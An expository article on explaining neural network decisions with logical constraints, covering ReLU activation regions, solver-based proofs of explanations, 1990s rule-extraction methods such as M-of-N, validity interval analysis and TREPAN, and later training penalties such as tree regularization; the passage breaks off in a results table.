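# Explaining neural network decisions with logical constraints, and training networks to fit the explanations

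## What it means to explain a decision with constraints

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or the results of a patient's blood tests, and assigns the list to one of several classes. It does this through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from that arithmetic. Explainable artificial intelligence is the research field that tries to supply the reason, and one branch of it uses constraints. A constraint is a condition, such as an equation or an inequality, that an input either meets or does not meet. For a network that screens loan applications, an explanation might be that income above 40,000 and no missed payments lead to approval, whatever the rest of the form contains. This explanation is correct only if the network approves every possible application that meets both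 conditions, including applications nobody has ever filed. Methods in this branch aim to prove that their explanations are correct in this sense.

A proof needs a precise description of the network, and most of the work concerns one common and fairly simple type.

### ReLU networks and their on and off neurons

A feed-forward network consists of layers of computing units called neurons. Numbers enter at the input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and leave at the output layer, without looping back. Each hidden neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns any other sum into zero. A neuron is on when its sum is above zero and off otherwise. The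 output layer gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, use an example with two inputs and four hidden neurons, small enough to check by hand. All its biases are zero:

- First hidden layer: N11 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and N12 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- Second hidden layer: N21 = ReLU(0.5·N11 − 0.2·N12) and N22 = ReLU(−0.5·N11 + 0.1·N12)
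- Output scores: y1 = N21 − N22 and y2 = N22 − N21

Here, the input x1 lies between 0 and 1, and x2 lies between −1 and 1. The network predicts class 1 when y1 > y2 and class 2 when y2 > y1.

For the input (1, −1), the sum for N11 is 1 + 1 = 2, so N11 is on and outputs 2. The sum for N12 is 1 − 1 = 0, so N12 is off. In the second layer, N21 receives 0.5·2 − 0.2·0 = 1 and is on, while N22 receives −0.5·2 + 0.1·0 = −1 and is off. The scores are therefore y1 = 1 and y2 = −1, and the decision is class 1.

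The two scores tie on some inputs. At (1, 0.5), for example, the first layer outputs 0.5 and 1.5, and the second-layer sums are −0.05 and −0.10, so both second-layer neurons are off and both scores are zero. Ties fill about 6% of the box, and any proof about this network has to account for them.

### Why fixed states make the network linear

ReLU is the only nonlinear part of such a network. A neuron outputs its sum when it is on and zero when it is off, so once the state of every hidden neuron is fixed, the whole network computes one linear formula (plus a constant, if it has biases).

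Suppose N11 and N12 are both on. Then N11 = x1 − x2 and N12 = x1 + x2, so the sum for N21 is 0.5·(x1 − x2) − 0.2·(x1 + x2) = 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2. If N21 is also on and N22 is off, y1 equals that expression. Each state is also an inequality. "N11 is on" means x1 − x2 > 0, and "N21 is on" means 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2 > 0. Each hidden neuron contributes one inequality, which cuts the input space along a straight line (a flat surface when there are more inputs). The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a region with straight edges and no dents. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves this, including the number of inequalities, for networks of any depth.

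Four neurons allow 16 combinations of states. Only six of them occur in the box:

| N11, N12, N21, N22 | Inputs | Score y1 (y2 is −y1) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, off, on, off | x2 ≤ −x1, except (0, 0) | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | 1 |
| on, on, on, off | −x1 < x2 < (3/7)·x1 | 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2 | 1 |
| on, on, off, off | (3/7)·x1 ≤ x2 ≤ (2/3)·x1, except (0, 0) | 0 | tie |
| on, on, off, on | (2/3)·x1 < x2 < x1 | 0.4·x1 − 0.6·x2 | 2 |
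| off, on, off, on | x2 ≥ x1, except (0, 0) | −0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2 | 2 |
| off, off, off, off | (0, 0) only | 0 | tie |

Papers often call the pieces in such a table "linear regions", but they define the term differently. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions in common use that do not agree with one another. Some authors count sets of inputs with the same on/off states, others count pieces on which the output follows one formula, and some leave out pieces without area. The paper's example network, with six hidden neurons, has three, four, five or seven regions depending on the definition. The box above has six regions by on/off states, or five if the single point (0, 0) does not count. Two neighbouring regions can also share one formula, and the network is then linear over an area larger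 than either of them.

### A score is not a guarantee

The most familiar explanations of neural networks give each input feature a number for its importance, rather than stating conditions. SHAP, the best-known tool of this type, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It computes the average output when some features are fixed at their actual values and the others vary. A feature's Shapley value is the change in this average when that feature is added to the fixed group, averaged over all orders in which the features can be added. For the example network at (1, −1), with inputs spread evenly over the box, the exact Shapley values for the score y1 round to 0.19 for x1 and 0.60 for x2.

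A reader can learn from these numbers that x2 mattered more, but not that x2 = −1 alone guarantees class 1. When x2 is −1, N12 is off and N11 is on for every x1 in the box, so the first row of the table applies and the network predicts class 1. Fixing x1 at 1 does not guarantee class 1, since (1, 1) belongs to class 2.

In that case the ranking is at least in the right order, but it can also be wrong. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows this with a model of two features that each take the value 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs −1/2 if x2 = 0 and 3/2 if x2 = 1. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and x1 = 1 guarantees it. The average output is 3/4 with nothing fixed, 1 with x1 fixed, 5/4 with x2 fixed and 1 with both fixed. Fixing x1 therefore raises the average by 1/4 if x1 is fixed first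 and lowers it by 1/4 if x1 is fixed second, so its score is zero. The score of x2, which guarantees nothing, is 1/4. The paper also gives smooth versions of the example, so jumps in the output are not the cause.

Average influence, which SHAP measures, is a legitimate thing to measure and was never a guarantee, but people who see a zero beside a feature will conclude that the feature played no part. It is harder to say how often this misleads them in practice. Létoffé and colleagues also define a corrected score, in which a set of features is worth 1 if fixing it guarantees the prediction and 0 if not, and they compared its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets. The average overlap between top features, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings have essentially no correlation,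 but that fits the digit results better than the iris results. In this comparison, they checked the guarantee only on sampled inputs, because a full check on complex models required too much computation.

### From "explanation implies decision" to a question for a solver

Nobody can test every input in a box, because there are infinitely many. The way around this is to look for a single input that breaks the explanation, and to use a program that can establish that none exists. Such a program is a solver: it finds values that meet a set of constraints, or proves that there are no such values. To check whether a condition guarantees class 1, the solver receives four groups of constraints at once:

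- the network, with one equation or case distinction per neuron
- the permitted range of the inputs
- the explanation
- the negated decision, which for class 1 is y1 ≤ y2

Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample, an input that fits the explanation but does not get class 1. If there is no solution, every input that fits the explanation gets class 1, so the explanation is proved.

The ReLU is the only part that is awkward to write as a constraint. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) handles it with a switch that is either 0 or 1. For N11, the constraint would be x1 − x2 = N11 − s, with N11 and s both at least zero. When the switch is 1, N11 must be zero, so the neuron is off and its sum, which is zero or negative, equals −s. When the switch is 0, s must be zero and N11 equals its sum. Everything else is linear,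 and standard optimisation software can process it.

Three candidate explanations for the decision at (1, −1) show how the answers come out.

The condition x1 = 1 fails. A solver could return the counterexample (1, 1), where N11 is off, N12 is 2, N22 is 0.2 and the scores are −0.2 and 0.2.

The condition x2 ≤ 0 also fails, but only at the point (0, 0), where all neurons are off and the scores tie. Random testing within the box would almost never find this point. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a survey of the field by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, negates a decision by requiring another class to score strictly higher. Under that definition, a tie would not count against the explanation, so x2 ≤ 0 would pass.

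The condition x2 < 0 holds, and the proof is short. Since x1 is at least zero, x1 − x2 is positive and N11 is on. N12 could be on or off, so the solver tries both. If N12 is off, N21 receives 0.5·(x1 − x2), which is positive, and N22 receives the negative of that. If N12 is on, N21 receives 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2, which is also positive, and N22 receives −0.4·x1 + 0.6·x2, which is negative. In both cases N21 is on, N22 is off and y1 is greater than y2, which contradicts the negated decision, so there is no solution.

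With more than two classes, the solver has to rule out every rival class. *Prophecy*, a tool for finding and checking rules of this kind (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), runs one query per rival and rules that class out if the query has no solution.

The proof for x2 < 0 needed a single split into two cases, but a network with n hidden neurons can require as many as 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all instances. Their solver delays the splits and often avoids most of them. They used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Solvers built for neural networks are called verifiers, and a yearly competition now compares them using shared formats and identical hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026)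 report on the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

A "no solution" answer is harder to check than a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. The evidence for "no solution" is a tree of cases with a contradiction at the end of each branch (*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, 2025), and most verifiers do not record that tree. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) counts only a handful that do, and presents a verifier whose proofs an independent program can check. Anyone who uses a verifier that produces no proof has to trust that its code is free of errors.

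Even a correct proof covers only what the query specifies. The query includes the input range. If x1 could go down to −1, the condition x2 < 0 would no longer guarantee the class, because at (−1, −0.5) all four neurons are off and the scores tie. Many methods deliberately let inputs move only a small distance from the original, which makes the proof easier but the guarantee weaker. The query also includes the arithmetic. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) encode the network with exact numbers, because sound solving is much harder with the rounded numbers that computers use. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the class and not the model's confidence. On the example network, x2 < 0 covers (1, −1), where the scores are 1 and −1, and also (0, −0.01), where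 they are 0.005 and −0.005.

### How much a condition covers, and how short it is

A decision usually has many correct explanations. The least informative one simply repeats the input: "x1 = 1 and x2 = −1" guarantees class 1 for one point. What makes an explanation useful is that it reaches further, and the natural measure is its covered region, the set of all inputs that satisfy it. For the decision at (1, −1) the possibilities include these:

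| Condition | Form | Share of the box covered |
|---|---|---|
| x2 = −1 | fixed value | none (a line has no area) |
| N11 on and N12 off | states of hidden neurons | 25% |
| x2 < 0 | interval | 50% |
| x2 < (3/7)·x1 | relation between inputs | 61% |

The last condition covers all of class 1 because it relates the two inputs to each other, which neither a fixed value nor an interval can do. The survey by Kolárik and colleagues orders the field by the form these conditions take, from fixed values through intervals to formulas of any shape, and notes that the freer the shape, the harder the formula is to read. This problem is hard to see with two inputs, but with hundreds, a relation among them can fill pages.

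Length is the other common measure of an explanation. An explanation is minimal if removing any single part loses the guarantee. *FAME* (2026) defines minimality this way for sets of input features. An explanation is smallest if no other explanation has fewer parts. The pattern "N11 on and N12 off" is minimal because removing the condition on N12 admits the tie at (1, 0.5), and removing the condition on N11 admits the tie at (0, 0). It is not smallest, because "N21 on" guarantees class 1 by itself. If N21 is on, 0.5·N11 exceeds 0.2·N12, so the sum for N22 is negative, N22 is off and y1 is positive.

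Finding a smallest explanation can take much more computation than finding a minimal one. To find a minimal explanation, a program can start from the full input and try to drop each part once, with one solver call per part. Finding a smallest one can require exponentially many calls. Ignatiev and colleagues measured both on small networks with a single hidden layer. On hepatitis records with 19 features, minimal explanations averaged 11.4 features and took 0.06 seconds each, while smallest ones averaged 9.4 features and took 2.9 seconds. On three of their twelve datasets, the search for smallest explanations did not get through all the records in half an hour. They doubted that the shorter explanations were worth the extra computation, and these results support that doubt. A short explanation also does not necessarily cover many inputs. For example, x2 = −1 and x2 < 0 both mention one feature,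 but the first covers a line and the second covers half the box.

### One decision or a whole class, inputs or hidden neurons

The solver query for x2 < 0 did not include the input (1, −1). The condition explains class 1, and it explains the decision at (1, −1) because that input satisfies it. Kolárik and colleagues build their definition this way. A logical explanation of a class is any condition that some input can satisfy and that guarantees the class, and it is local if it covers the particular input being explained. Someone who was refused a loan wants a local explanation, a condition that fits their own application. An engineer who has to approve the network wants conditions that together cover most of a class. One condition will rarely be enough for that, because the inputs of a class are usually scattered over many regions.

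The other choice is whether the conditions describe inputs or hidden neurons. Conditions on inputs use quantities that people already understand, at least when the inputs are things like age or speed rather than single pixels. Conditions on hidden neurons specify that some neurons are on and others are off, and leave the rest free. These conditions can be very compact, such as "N21 on", and they follow the network's own way of grouping inputs, but someone has to translate them before people can understand them.

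The translation is easy only in some cases. Gopinath and colleagues prove that a pattern corresponds to a single region with straight edges if it also fixes every neuron that feeds into the ones it names. The pattern "N11 on and N12 off" meets this condition, since only inputs feed those two neurons, and it translates into x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. The pattern "N21 on" doesn't meet it, and covers the first two rows of the table of states, where the network follows different formulas. The regions for those two rows happen to combine into a single region with a straight edge, x2 < (3/7)·x1. In a larger network the regions may not combine this way, and their number can double with every neuron in the earlier layers that the pattern leaves unfixed. Fixing all those neurons avoids the problem, but Gopinath and colleagues warn that the resulting region may contain little more than the original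 input.

Researchers have tried both to find such conditions in existing networks and to change the training so that the finished network has simple conditions. Work on existing networks has proved which input features are enough for a decision, and has used the on/off patterns of hidden neurons to derive proved conditions for a class. A network with y1 = ReLU(−x2) − ReLU(x2) and y2 = −y1 would need just one condition, x2 < 0, to explain all of class 1. It would make the same decisions as the example network on five sixths of the box, so whether the simpler explanation is worth having depends on which network is right on the other sixth.

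## The 1990s: extracting rules from small networks and retraining on them

Both lines of work go back to around 1990. Networks were small then, and their neurons applied the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rather than ReLU. The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the sum z is zero. Most early methods simplified it by treating a neuron as outputting 1 (on) when its sum is above zero and 0 (off) otherwise. If the inputs are yes/no features coded as 1 and 0, each neuron is then equivalent to a logical rule that a program can work out from the weights.

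### Searching for weights that force a neuron on

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, illustrates the search with a single neuron that has five yes/no inputs. The neuron is on when

6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 0·x4 − 4·x5 > 9

If x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false, the left side is at least 10 whatever x3 and x4 are, because neither has a negative weight. "x1 and x2 and not x5" is therefore a correct rule. It is also minimal; without "not x5", for example, the left side can fall to 6. The search finds two more minimal rules, "x1 and x3 and not x5" and "x1 and x2 and x3".

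The number of candidate rules makes this search difficult. A rule can require each feature to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so n features give 3ⁿ candidates. The signs of the weights reduce this to 2ⁿ, because requiring a feature with a negative weight to be true can never help turn the neuron on, but 30 features still give more than a billion candidates. *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) introduced a search of this type, the KT algorithm, and applied it to a network that detected wind shear from infrared sensors. According to Craven, Fu kept the search manageable by limiting the number of conditions in a rule. Saito and Nakano had already tried a limit of four conditions in 1988 and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs.

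That count comes from Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, who wanted shorter lists. Their two tasks were to recognise promoters, the short DNA sequences that start gene expression, and to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA. For each task, they translated rules from the biological literature into the initial weights of a network, trained it on examples and then extracted the revised rules.

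Their first method, SUBSET, searches for sets of positive weights that exceed a neuron's threshold, and then for sets of negative weights that would cancel them. The second method, M-of-N, uses the fact that many of the resulting rules are variants of each other. Craven's three rules, for example, all say "x1, and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}". To find such rules without listing every combination, the program takes these steps for each neuron:

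1. Group weights of similar size, and replace each weight with its group's average.
2. Remove groups that cannot affect whether the neuron is on, or that never do so on the training examples.
3. Retrain only the thresholds, to compensate for these changes.
4. Write what remains as a rule that counts true conditions.

In Towell and Shavlik's illustration, a unit has seven incoming weights, four averaging 1.1 and three averaging 6.1. If the threshold were 11, two large weights would exceed it (12.2), but one large weight and all four small ones would not (10.5). The small weights can therefore be removed, and the rule becomes "at least 2 of the 3 inputs with large weights".

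The promoter network had 228 input units and about 3,000 connections, and the dataset had only 106 examples. SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, whereas M-of-N produced nine rules for a network trained on all the examples. Some of the nine still contained weighted sums, and Towell and Shavlik called them "somewhat murky". On the training examples, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for the SUBSET rules. On new examples, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks.

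The M-of-N rules match the networks' correct decisions much better than their errors. When the promoter network was wrong, the rules agreed with it only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the splice-junction network. Errors were rare because the networks had been trained on these examples, but someone investigating an error would usually get rules that lead to a different decision.

Even if the rule for every neuron were correct, the rules together could still be wrong about the network, because they treat each neuron as a switch that is either on or off. If all five inputs in Craven's example are true, the neuron's sum exceeds the threshold by 1, and a sigmoid would output 0.73. The rules count this as 1. Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives two such outputs with weights of 4 and has a threshold of 7. According to the rules, its input is 8 and it is on, but its real input is about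 5.8 and it is off.

### Validity interval analysis: proving a rule for the whole network

Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, dropped the switch simplification and checked rules against the network as a whole. The rules have the form "if every input lies in its given interval, the class is C". To check one, validity interval analysis looks for a contradiction between the rule's conditions and the opposite decision:

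1. Assign an interval to every input and neuron. The rule supplies the input intervals, and a sigmoid neuron starts with the full range from 0 to 1.
2. Add the negated decision as a constraint on the outputs.
3. Go forwards through the layers. For each neuron, compute the lowest and highest sum that the intervals of the previous layer allow, and shrink the neuron's interval to match.
4. Go backwards. For each neuron or input, compute the lowest and highest value that is compatible with the intervals of the next layer, and shrink again.
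5. Repeat until the intervals stop shrinking. If one becomes empty, there is no counterexample and the rule is correct.

Each of these minimum and maximum calculations is a linear program, an optimisation problem with only linear constraints, which standard algorithms can solve. The constraints stay linear despite the sigmoid because it always rises, so any limit on a neuron's output translates into a limit on its sum.

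The procedure also works for ReLU, where an output of zero means the sum is zero or less. In the example network with two inputs and four hidden neurons, negating the decision in the rule "if x2 ≤ −0.2, then class 1" gives y1 ≤ y2, which is the same as N21 ≤ N22.

| Value | After going forwards | After going backwards |
|---|---|---|
| N11 | 0.2 to 2 | 0.2 to 0.32 |
| N12 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
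| N21 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| N22 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 0 to 1 | empty |

The forward pass is inconclusive because it allows N21 and N22 to tie at zero. It allows this because it combines the lowest N11, which requires x1 = 0, with the highest N12, which requires x1 = 1, even though no single input can meet both requirements.

The backward pass removes the tie. N22 is zero, so the negated decision forces N21 to be zero too, which means 0.5·N11 ≤ 0.2·N12. Since N12 is at most 0.8, N11 is at most 0.32, and since N11 is at least 0.2, N12 is at least 0.5. In terms of the inputs, x1 − x2 ≤ 0.32 and x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5. With x2 at most −0.2, the first inequality requires x1 ≤ 0.12 and the second requires x1 ≥ 0.7. No value of x1 meets both, so the rule is correct.

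Gallant's 1993 method, which Craven describes, used only forward intervals and would have rejected this correct rule. Thrun's version accepts more rules, but it still considers one pair of layers at a time and can miss a contradiction that involves several layers. If no interval becomes empty, the rule may be right or wrong. Showing that it is wrong takes a counterexample or a second run that proves the opposite class. Modern verifiers also compute ranges layer by layer, a technique now called bound propagation, and split the problem into cases when the ranges don't settle the answer.

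To find rules, Thrun started from a single input with a known decision and widened an interval around each of its values in small steps, as long as the analysis could prove that the decision held throughout the intervals. The main test was a robot arm with five joints, mounted on a table. A network with five hidden neurons predicted the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles, and a configuration counted as safe if the tip was not below the table surface. One rule said that the arm is safe if the second joint angle is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°. This rule used only two of the ten interval limits and covered 17.1% of all configurations.

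Most rules covered far less. On average, the first 10 rules together covered 30.2% of the configurations, 1,000 rules covered 61.6% and 10,000 rules covered 84.4%. The boundary between safe and unsafe is curved, so no finite number of boxes can fill the space up to it. The proofs also apply only to the network's predictions, not to the arm itself, so a configuration that the network wrongly predicts to be safe can satisfy a correct rule and still damage the robot.

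### TREPAN: a decision tree fitted to the network's answers

A program can also run the network on many inputs without examining its weights. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, did this with TREPAN, which builds a decision tree, where each path is a sequence of questions that ends in a class. TREPAN labels the training examples with the network's answers instead of the true classes. It then repeatedly expands the branch that receives the most inputs on which the tree and the network disagree, since expanding that branch could improve their agreement the most.

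Ordinary tree-building programs run short of data in the lower branches, so TREPAN generates new inputs that meet all the conditions on the path to a branch and runs the network on them. It considers at least 1,000 inputs before choosing a question. Questions can have the M-of-N form, and in the paper's experiments a tree could have at most 15 questions. The table compares the trees with the networks and with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data.

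| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN agrees with network | Questions in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Party of members of Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

TREPAN also worked on larger models. In his thesis, Craven applied it to groups of twenty networks that diagnosed telephone faults, with an average of about 10,800 weights and biases per group. The resulting trees used an average of only 9.5 questions and agreed with the groups on 89.3% of test cases.

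None of this proves anything about the network. TREPAN stops expanding a branch when it is statistically confident that nearly all inputs there (95% in these experiments) get the same class. This rule allows exceptions within a branch, and a person whose case follows that branch cannot tell whether theirs is one.

In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou distinguishes using a network to find good rules about the data from finding rules that describe the network, and argues that accuracy should not count towards the second goal. By that standard, TREPAN's accuracy advantage over C4.5 is a reason to use its trees for prediction, but only their agreement with the network is evidence that they explain it. For promoters, the tree differed from the network on one test case in seven.

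### RuleNet: training, extracting rules and putting them back

All these methods finish training before extraction begins, apart from M-of-N's adjustment of the thresholds. *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing* (McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky, 1992) made extraction part of training. Its network, RuleNet, rearranges strings of four letters. Under a typical rule, if the first letter belongs to group W and the third to group Y, the network swaps the first two letters, replaces the third with "a" and keeps the fourth, turning "abcd" into "baad". RuleNet has to learn both the rules and the groups from examples.

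The design gives each rule its own condition neuron and its own set of weights for the action. McMillan and colleagues also worked out which patterns of weights correspond exactly to a readable rule, and called them templates. In the template for "W in first place and Y in third place", two weights have the same value φ, all other weights are zero and the bias is −1.5φ. The sum is 0.5φ if both parts hold and negative otherwise. Changing the bias to −0.5φ turns the "and" into "or".

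Training starts with a single rule. After 500 to 5,000 passes through the examples, the program replaces the learned condition and action weights with the nearest template, adds another rule and resumes training. It repeats this cycle until the rules cover all the examples. In one run, two rules covered 24.5% of the training examples after 8,000 passes, and five rules covered all of them after 20,000. Because the templates replace the learned weights, the rules are part of the network rather than an approximate description of it, although the neurons that sort letters into groups are still ordinary learned ones.

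McMillan and colleagues generated 14 training sets from known rules. RuleNet recovered exactly those rules in nearly every run that covered its training set. On four of these sets, with 45 to 120 training examples each, it got all 1,380 to 1,995 test strings right, while two networks without templates got 7% to 35% right. The comparison heavily favours RuleNet, because the correct answer was always a set of rules that its templates could express. In a language task, RuleNet had to determine the role of each noun in a sentence, such as whether the window is the thing that breaks. It learned six rules from 152 sentences, and these rules gave the correct roles for 84% of 1,307 new sentences.

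### Penalties and pruning for more readable weights

A gentler way to influence training is to penalize weights that are hard to translate into rules. Craven describes several such proposals. Blasig's penalty, from 1994, pushed each weight towards −6, 0 or 6 and each bias towards an odd multiple of 3. A neuron with two weights of 6 computes "and" if its bias is −9 and "or" if its bias is −3. Setiono and Liu (1995) removed weights one by one and pushed the others towards zero, then limited each hidden neuron to a few output values and retrained the network to compensate. They obtained short rule sets, but from networks with few hidden neurons.

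Craven's own variant prepared ordinary networks for the M-of-N method, which needs weights that fall into groups. It used soft weight-sharing, a technique by Nowlan and Hinton, and minimised

C = λE − Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ·pⱼ(wᵢ)

Here, E is the usual prediction error and wᵢ are the weights. Each pⱼ is a bell curve, πⱼ is its share of the mixture, and λ determines how much the error counts relative to the penalty. The penalty is large for a weight far from the centre of every curve, so training pulls the weights into clusters. Each neuron had five curves, and the program adjusted their positions and widths during training.

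Craven also extracted rules from networks trained without the penalty, which shows the penalty's effect. In predicting stress in English words, the penalty shortened the rule sets by an average of 108 conditions, from about 725, without changing their accuracy. On promoters it made essentially no difference. The penalty applied to the weights, in the hope that this would shorten the rules, whereas tree regularization, a 2017 method, penalises the size of the explanation itself.

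Craven raised a more general objection to special training. People want explanations of neural networks because ordinary networks are often the most accurate models for a task. A network with a restricted design or an extra penalty may learn something different, so explaining it doesn't explain the ordinary network. The objection matters less if the readable network is equally accurate, which has to be measured for each task.

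### Why larger networks defeated these methods

Methods that extract rules for each neuron produce longer lists as the network grows, even if the function it computes is no more complicated. The individual rules also become harder to understand, because large networks often spread one concept over many neurons, so a rule for a single neuron may have no meaning a person could name. Towell and Shavlik avoided this problem by starting from rules whose terms biologists already knew, but their method required such rules. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) returned to M-of-N rules for much deeper image networks.

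Thrun's analysis did not need individual neurons to be meaningful, but checking each candidate rule required solving many linear programs, and there was no efficient way to search for good candidates. The intervals were also too conservative, so the rules were often narrower than necessary. Thrun doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for every network, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description". TREPAN only sampled the networks' answers, so it could handle the largest models of the group but could not give a guarantee.

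Thrun suggested making the method less cautious by optimising over several layers at once. The encoding that Ignatiev and colleagues used in 2018 covers all the layers together, so it can confirm every correct rule if the solver has enough time.

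## 2017 to 2025: training networks towards small trees and logic rules

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the correct answers. The program computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Developers can add other goals to the loss, as long as each one is a number with a useful gradient:

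loss = prediction error + λ · penalty

The factor λ determines how much the penalty counts. Two standard penalties add up the absolute values of the weights (L1) or their squares (L2), and both keep the weights small. The penalties of the 1990s also acted on the weights, but since 2017 researchers have tried to penalize properties of the explanation itself.

### Penalizing sensitivity to the wrong inputs

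Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, started with an explanation that is easy to put into a loss. The input gradient measures how quickly the output changes when one input changes slightly. A person marks the inputs that should not matter, and training penalizes any sensitivity to them with the term

λ₁ · Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log p_nk)²

Here, x_nd is input d of training example n, and p_nk is the predicted probability of class k for that example. A_nd is 1 if the person has marked the input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise.

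The main test used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. Without the penalty, the network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, it got about 96% of the test images right, matching its accuracy on ordinary digit images. In another test, two different rules separated the classes equally well, and with ordinary training the network always learned the same one. Marking that rule's pixels as irrelevant in 50 examples, 0.2% of the data, was enough to make the network use the other rule, as long as every training step included marked examples.

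An input gradient describes only how the scores change very close to an input. In the example network, both scores are flat at (1, 0.5), so both gradients are zero. But raising x2 by 0.2 gives class 2, and lowering it by 0.1 gives class 1. A gradient penalty can therefore be zero at an input where the decision depends heavily on the penalized feature. Someone also has to specify in advance which features are irrelevant, which is hard when the features are single pixels with no fixed meaning.

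### Tree regularization: penalizing the length of the explanation

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, wanted networks whose predictions a person could work out by hand in a reasonable time. They used a decision tree to measure how close a network is to this goal. TREPAN had fitted trees to finished networks, but here the tree is part of training. To measure the current network, the program takes three steps:

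1. Run the network on the training examples and record the classes it predicts.
2. Fit a decision tree to these predictions.
3. Count how many questions each example passes through in the tree, and take the average.

The result, the average path length, is the penalty in tree regularization. Wu and colleagues preferred it to the total number of questions in the tree because a large tree can still give most inputs a short path.

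For the example network, a tree with the single question "is x2 < 0?" has an average path length of 1 and matches the network on 83% of the box. A larger tree also checks, when x2 is not below 0, whether x2 < 0.2 and, if so, whether x1 > 0.5; it predicts class 1 if both hold. Half of the inputs then need one question, 40% need two and 10% need three, so the average path length rises to 1.6, and the agreement rises to 88%. The boundary between the classes is a slanted line, but each question compares one input with a fixed number, so a tree would need many questions to follow the line closely. The simpler network from the first section, with y1 = ReLU(−x2) − ReLU(x2), needs only the first question, and the tree matches it everywhere except on the line x2 = 0, where the scores tie. If both networks predict the data about equally well, tree regularization favours the simpler one.

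Gradient-based training cannot use the path length directly, because the gradient of that length is either zero or undefined. A tiny change in the weights usually changes none of the predictions, so the tree stays the same. When a prediction does change, the length can jump.

To get around this, Wu and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network to estimate the path length. Its input is the complete list of the main network's weights, W, and its output is an estimate Ω̂(W) of the true path length Ω(W). During training, the program saves sets of weights W₁, W₂ and so on, fits a tree for each and minimises

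Σⱼ (Ω(Wⱼ) − Ω̂(Wⱼ))² + a small L2 penalty

The estimator is a neural network and so has a gradient, which lets the main network's loss use its estimate in place of the true length. One training run supplies few examples for the estimator, so the program adds random sets of weights and weights from separate runs. It also retrains the estimator regularly on recent weights, because early ones become less relevant as the main network changes. On the speech data, this raised the time for one pass through the data from 2,116 to 3,977 seconds, or to an average of 2,191 seconds if the estimator was retrained only every 25 passes.

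### Results on medical and speech data

The experiments used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward. One dataset had hourly measurements from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, and another had records from 53,236 patients with HIV. The third had recordings of 630 English speakers, in which the network had to pick out stop consonants such as "b" and "g".

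Wu and colleagues evaluated predictions by AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The numbers in brackets in the table are average path lengths. For the two medical tasks, the AUC is for the named outcome only, but the path length is the total over all the outcomes the network predicts (five for sepsis).

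| Task | Ordinary network | Medium penalty | Strong penalty | Tree trained on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech: stop consonants | 0.96 (69) | 0.90 (28) | 0.71 (17) | 0.87 (59) |
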